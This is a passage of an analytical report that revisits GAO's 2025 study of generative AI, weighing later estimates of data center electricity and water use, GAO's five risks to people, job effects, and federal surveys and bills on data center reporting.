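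Forecasts have also been too low. BloombergNEF acknowledged that it had underestimated the capacity installed in 2025, according to Utility Dive. Its alternative scenario, based on expected deliveries of AI chips, differs from its main one by 42 GW in 2030. That gap is larger than all US data center demand in December 2025, which BloombergNEF put at 40 GW at the time. By contrast, Berkeley Lab lowered its estimates for recent years after finding that fewer AI chips had shipped than it had thought, but its new figure for 2028, 464 TWh, is still in the middle of its old range.

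### AI's share of the total

GAO called generative AI's share of data center electricity use unclear, and it still is. EPRI estimated in 2024 that AI of all kinds used 10 to 20 percent of data center electricity. The United Nations University report estimated AI's share at about 20 percent worldwide and projected that it would reach 40 percent by 2030.

Berkeley Lab expects a larger share in the United States. In its reference case, AI servers use 55 percent of all data center electricity in 2030, and between 53 and 59 percent in the cases that change one assumption. Including the overhead of the buildings that house the servers raises the reference figure to about 62 percent.

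None of these estimates separates generative AI from other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements or recommend videos, which can run on the same chips. Smith and colleagues do separate training models from using them to answer queries (inference). Using a market research firm's data, they assume that training took about 35 percent of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take 20 percent in 2030. If that is right, inference already uses more electricity nationally than training.

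### The size of data centers and the share used for cooling

GAO's household comparison for data centers of 100 to 1,000 MW almost certainly comes from EPRI's 2024 report, which has nearly the same sentence. But EPRI was describing the *capacities* of new data centers, which GAO called "energy needs". Berkeley Lab estimates that data centers use on average only about half of their grid-connection capacity. At that rate, a site with a 100 MW connection would use as much electricity as about 40,000 households, rather than the 80,000 GAO gives.

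The range also fits new sites better than existing ones. The 82 TWh in the Harvard-led study equals an average draw of 23 MW for each of the 403 facilities, while BloombergNEF expected nearly a quarter of new facilities to exceed 500 MW (Gülen, 2025, *Data center power demand to triple by 2035*). Some new projects exceed the top of GAO's range. Amazon told Indiana regulators that its data center in New Carlisle would have a capacity of 2,250 MW and could run at 90 percent of it. At that level it would use 17.7 TWh a year, as much as about 1.6 million households use at the rate GAO assumed.

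GAO's statement that cooling can take up to 40 percent of a data center's energy is out of date for AI facilities. EPRI gave 30 to 40 percent in 2024, and Lawson and colleagues still described 40 percent as typical in September 2026. PUE makes this easy to check:

share of electricity not used for computing = 1 − (1 ÷ PUE)

A data center's PUE would have to be at least 1.67 for cooling alone to use 40 percent of its energy. Berkeley Lab estimates a national average of 1.45 in 2024, which leaves 31 percent for cooling and all other non-computing uses. For sites serving AI equipment, it estimates 1.145, which leaves about 13 percent. Older and smaller data centers can still reach GAO's figure, but a modern AI data center would do so only if it were run very inefficiently.

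### National and local water use

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters (about 17 billion gallons) of water in 2023. That was three times the 2014 figure of 21.2 billion liters, which the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* cites. Indirect consumption at power plants was about 800 billion liters, 12 times the direct amount. Smith and colleagues did not estimate water use in their 2026 update, so the 2023 figures remain Berkeley Lab's latest.

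The direct figure is firmer than the indirect one only in that it involves fewer steps. The indirect figure implies 4.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 3.1 liters that Li and colleagues used for GPT-3. At their rate, the indirect total would be about 550 billion liters.

A July 2026 Congressional Research Service report put data centers' direct use at about 2 percent of total US water consumption. The true share must be far smaller if the report's 2023 figure of 17 billion gallons is right. If that volume were 2 percent of the total, the whole country would consume only 850 billion gallons a year, or about 7 gallons per person per day, including farm irrigation.

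A large data center can strain a town's water supply even if data centers use only a small share of the nation's water. Public water systems supply an estimated 97 percent of the water that data centers use on site, so a new facility usually competes with homes and businesses for the same treated water. The IEA equates the water use of a 100 MW site with that of 2,600 households. If water use rises in proportion to size, a 1,000 MW site would use as much as 26,000 households, more than many small utilities could supply without new wells or pipes.

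Data centers with evaporative cooling need the most water during the hottest parts of the day and year, when other customers may also be using more and supplies may be at their lowest. Utilities have to plan for that peak, which an annual total doesn't show. Treated wastewater can replace drinking water for cooling, but only where a town has enough to spare and separate pipes to deliver it.

The power plants that supply a data center often get their water from elsewhere, sometimes from several other river basins, so the town that supplies the cooling water does not necessarily supply the larger amount of water used to generate the electricity. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 66 data centers completed or under construction in central Arizona. Some are served by the water systems of Phoenix, Tucson, Mesa and Scottsdale, which all get a significant part of their supply from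 the Colorado River.

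## Risks to people and the policy options

In the half of the report about people, GAO listed five risks: unsafe systems, lack of data privacy, cybersecurity concerns, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO's summary gave no number or probability for any of them, so readers cannot check them against later figures as they can GAO's estimates of electricity and water. GAO said definitive statements were difficult because generative AI was evolving rapidly and private developers did not disclose some key technical information.

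### The five risks

GAO used "unsafe systems" broadly, to cover inaccurate information, undesirable content and help for people with malicious aims. A false answer to an honest question is a product fault, but a system that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its user wants. GAO also mentioned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, often of real people.

GAO returned to deliberate misuse eight months later in a *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) and concluded that no current generative AI system is immune to it, even with safeguards in place. GAO did not estimate how often misuse succeeds or how much harm it does.

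Generative AI creates privacy risks because developers train models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, some of it personal, and users add more personal data in their prompts. In its July 2025 audit of federal agencies, GAO cited risks listed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including unauthorized use or disclosure of health and biometric information, and de-anonymization, which means identifying the people in a supposedly anonymous dataset. The audit did not measure how often personal data leaks. Officials at 10 of the 12 agencies in the audit said that existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could be an obstacle to adopting generative AI. Privacy rules may therefore be slowing some government uses.

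Attackers may get a company's generative AI system to reveal business secrets or customers' details. They can also use generative AI to carry out attacks. GAO cited an academic study which found that AI could cut the cost of phishing, or tricking people into giving up passwords and other information, by more than 95 percent. Savings that large could make it worthwhile for criminals to target people they would once have ignored. But this is an estimate of the attackers' costs, and the losses also depend on how many attacks they launch and how well people defend themselves.

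Bias can be unintentional, for example when a model learns from records of unfair past decisions. A month after the generative AI study, GAO warned in a separate report that AI can amplify existing risks to fair lending, according to Route Fifty's *AI use in financial services could add to bias risks, GAO warns* (2025). That report covered AI in financial services generally, so it is weak evidence about generative AI.

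In a passage quoted by 404 Media, GAO expected that a lack of accountability would probably make any harm worse, because it would be hard to identify who was responsible. For example, if a bank wrongly rejects a loan application using one company's software, which runs on another company's model, the bank can blame the software company, which can blame the model's developer. The applicant may not even know the developer was involved.

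### Why harm is hard to foresee and trace

GAO traced much of this to two gaps in knowledge. One is that generative AI systems are largely "black boxes". MeriTalk quoted GAO as saying that "even the designers do not fully understand how the systems generate outputs". Developers therefore have a limited ability to anticipate problems and can only deal with them as they arise. Testing a small version first doesn't solve this, because larger models may have abilities that nobody would predict from smaller ones, as GAO noted in the first report of its generative AI series.

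The other gap is data provenance, or where the training data came from. Many companies publish model cards, but GAO found that the cards often contain limited information about training data. This makes it hard for independent researchers to evaluate the training or work out why a model behaves as it does.

These gaps make harm much harder to explain than to detect. A researcher can give a model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the answers, without knowing anything about the training data. Even full disclosure of that data might not show why the answers differ, since a developer could publish every document it used and still be unable to explain a particular answer. GAO's options for human effects include more transparency, but its summary does not propose research into how models work internally.

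### Jobs and other effects

Besides the five risks, GAO named job losses, the spread of false information and threats to national security as possible effects of generative AI. The full report also covers benefits and challenges in public services, labor markets, education, and research and development, according to the law firm Akin's *GAO Issues Report on Generative AI’s Environmental and Human Effects* (2025).

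In March, almost a year after the GAO report, the Congressional Research Service (2026) was still setting out frameworks for understanding how generative AI might affect labor markets. Economists had used some of these frameworks for earlier waves of technology. Congress was already concerned about automation in 1962, when it passed a law to help workers who were displaced by it. A newer worry is that generative AI could devalue skills that people acquired through expensive education. None of this shows whether AI has reduced employment overall, because researchers would need to separate the effect of AI from everything else that leads employers to hire or cut staff.

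Counting AI projects doesn't measure the effect on work either. Of the 282 generative AI uses that GAO counted at federal agencies in 2024, 84 were being planned and 75 were in acquisition or development, so more than half had not reached testing. The other 123 were in testing, in operation or retired. Sixty-one percent of the 282 were for internal support, such as improving written communications, summarizing reports and finding information. These tools could save staff time without eliminating jobs, or they could reduce the need for new hires, and the agencies' inventories don't record which.

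### GAO's options and their drawbacks

GAO gave policymakers three options for environmental effects and three for human effects, each with a drawback.

| Area | Option | Drawback, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Maintain the status quo | Current efforts may fall short, given gaps in knowledge and uncertain demand |
| Environment | Improve data collection and reporting | Companies may consider the data proprietary, and generative AI is hard to separate from other computing |
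| Environment | Encourage innovation in efficiency | It may require better data first, and industry may resist until costs are clearer |
| People | Maintain the status quo | Existing policies, some not fully implemented, may not address generative AI's specific risks |
| People | Encourage use of AI frameworks | Testing and outside review may be costly, slow and insufficient, and frameworks may not keep up with the technology |
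| People | Share best practices and set standards | Consensus among many public and private bodies takes time and resources |

The environmental options overlap. Even without new policies, companies would keep working on more efficient chips and models because electricity costs them money. GAO's option of encouraging innovation would add government support, but without better reporting it would be hard to tell whether that support had worked. Efficiency alone may not reduce total consumption, since energy per query can fall steeply while the number of queries rises even faster, as the estimates for ChatGPT show.

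GAO suggested addressing human effects with frameworks such as its own AI Accountability Framework and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both are guides to finding and managing risks, and neither is binding on private companies. GAO also suggested that developers write acceptable use policies that state what customers may not do with a product. These policies make it clearer who is at fault when a customer breaks them, but someone determined to misuse the product can ignore them.

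The status quo was changing as GAO finished its report. President Trump rescinded the main 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and in April the White House budget office replaced its AI guidance for agencies. Under the new guidance, agencies must write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI. They must also assess the impact of any "high-impact" AI, such as a system that affects people's privacy or access to certain benefits, before deploying it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive specific requirements after a written risk assessment, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days.

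This goes further than GAO's option, but only for federal agencies. In the July audit, GAO found that agencies were using existing frameworks to write their own policies. Officials at four of them said rapid changes in the technology complicated the work, a problem similar to the drawback of frameworks that GAO had described in April.

### Federal surveys of data centers

The reporting option has had the most activity since 2025. After its earlier pilot survey received few responses, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three more pilots in March 2026, one in Texas, one in Washington state, and one covering Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. Participation was voluntary, so the companies that answered may not be typical, and a company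 with several sites could report on just one.

EIA told Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots, which were to end by 30 September (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity (Voltgrid News, *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*, 2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, which would take 12,200 hours and cost respondents about $1.16 million in total. Each response would take less than nine hours and cost about $830, a small expense for a data center.

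The proposal does not specify whether responding would be mandatory, as EIA had earlier planned. If it is voluntary and the response rate is 18 percent, as in the pilot, EIA would receive about 250 responses instead of 1,400. It would then have to estimate the rest, much as researchers do now. The public comment period closes on 26 January 2027, and the budget office must still approve the form.

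If the survey goes ahead in 2027, it will collect data for 2026, which would give the government its own figure for that year to compare with the projection GAO cited. EIA would publish only aggregate statistics, which partly addresses GAO's concern about proprietary data, but outsiders could not use them to check an individual company's claims. The proposal covers energy and energy-related characteristics, so it may not produce a figure for water.

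Congress has also approved a way to collect some of the same data from utilities. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mainly covers permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It would also require utilities to report separately the electricity they sell to data centers (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). EIA would change its existing Form 861 to include computing sites, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on 19 November, and Congress gave final approval on 1 December and sent it to President Trump (Patel, 2026, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump*).

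Collecting sales figures from utilities would not depend on data centers' willingness to answer a survey, because utilities already meter what they sell. But the figures would not include electricity that a data center generates for itself. EIA asked about energy sources in its pilots, and if it also does so in the national survey, each collection could provide some of the data the other lacks.

### Other bills on reporting

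Several narrower bills had made less progress as of their last recorded actions. Any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4213 | Require yearly energy and water reports from sites with peak demand of 25 MW or more | Referred to a Senate committee, March 2026 |
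| POWER Act (H.R. 9019) | Require the Energy Department to report to Congress on certain new projects | Referred to a House committee, May 2026 |
| Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Have NIST develop best practices for measuring energy use | Advanced by a House committee, June 2026 |
| Data Center Resource Disclosure Act | Have the Commerce Department survey data centers' use of resources | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |

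Senator Richard Durbin's S. 4213, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, is the most detailed. Operators would report each site's energy and water use by month, which would show summer peaks that can't be seen in annual totals. They would also report the site's water source, its average efficiency and projections for at least five years. The reports would normally go to the states. Operators in states without a reporting program would report to federal agencies and face fines of $20,000 a day for negligent violations. The public would see only regional totals without proprietary information, but affected local governments could request the reports.

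The bill counts only water consumed on site, so the new totals would leave out the much larger amount consumed at power plants. The 25 MW threshold also excludes many data centers, possibly including some hyperscale ones. The hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study drew 23 MW on average, although their peak demand would have been higher. For planned sites, the bill sets the threshold at 25 megawatts of "energy use", which it elsewhere defines in kilowatt-hours. The sponsors would need to fix this confusion of power with energy.

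Representative Chip Roy's *Public Oversight of Water and Energy Reporting Act* (2026), the POWER Act, is much narrower. It covers only projects that qualify under a 2025 executive order on faster federal permitting, and excludes sites run by certain federal agencies. The Energy Department would have to report how much water each site takes from public systems, how many sites generate all their own power, and who paid to connect sites to the grid. The reports are supposed to cover electricity use, but the list of required items does not include the amount consumed. BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, shows no action since the bill was referred to committee in May.

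The House Science Committee advanced the *Data Center Energy Measurement and Standards Act* (2026) a week after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker. Better standards would help readers interpret figures such as the 160 billion gallons of water a year that Rep. Subramanyam's office gave in support of the bill. That figure is about nine times Berkeley Lab's 2023 estimate of direct use, but well below the lab's estimate of roughly 229 billion gallons, which includes water used by power plants. Readers can't tell whether it conflicts with either estimate without knowing what it covers. AIP also lists the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act of 2026*, which had two Democratic cosponsors and no Republican cosponsors.

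There is little reason to credit GAO with these measures. Senator Markey introduced a bill on measuring AI's environmental effects before GAO finished its study, and neither S. 4213 nor the POWER Act mentions GAO. The stated purpose of Roy's bill is to protect water and farmland and to avoid federal subsidies for data centers that would not otherwise be viable.

GAO's reporting option was also broader in that it covered developers, who would disclose details of their models and the energy, carbon and water involved in training and using them. S. 4213 and the EIA survey focus on data centers, and Form 861 focuses on the utilities that supply them. A cloud company may run one customer's chatbot, another's payroll system and its own advertising software in the same building, and a meter on that building records their combined electricity use. To separate out generative AI, the operator would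 have to track which chips ran which jobs, and the developer would have to say what the jobs were for.
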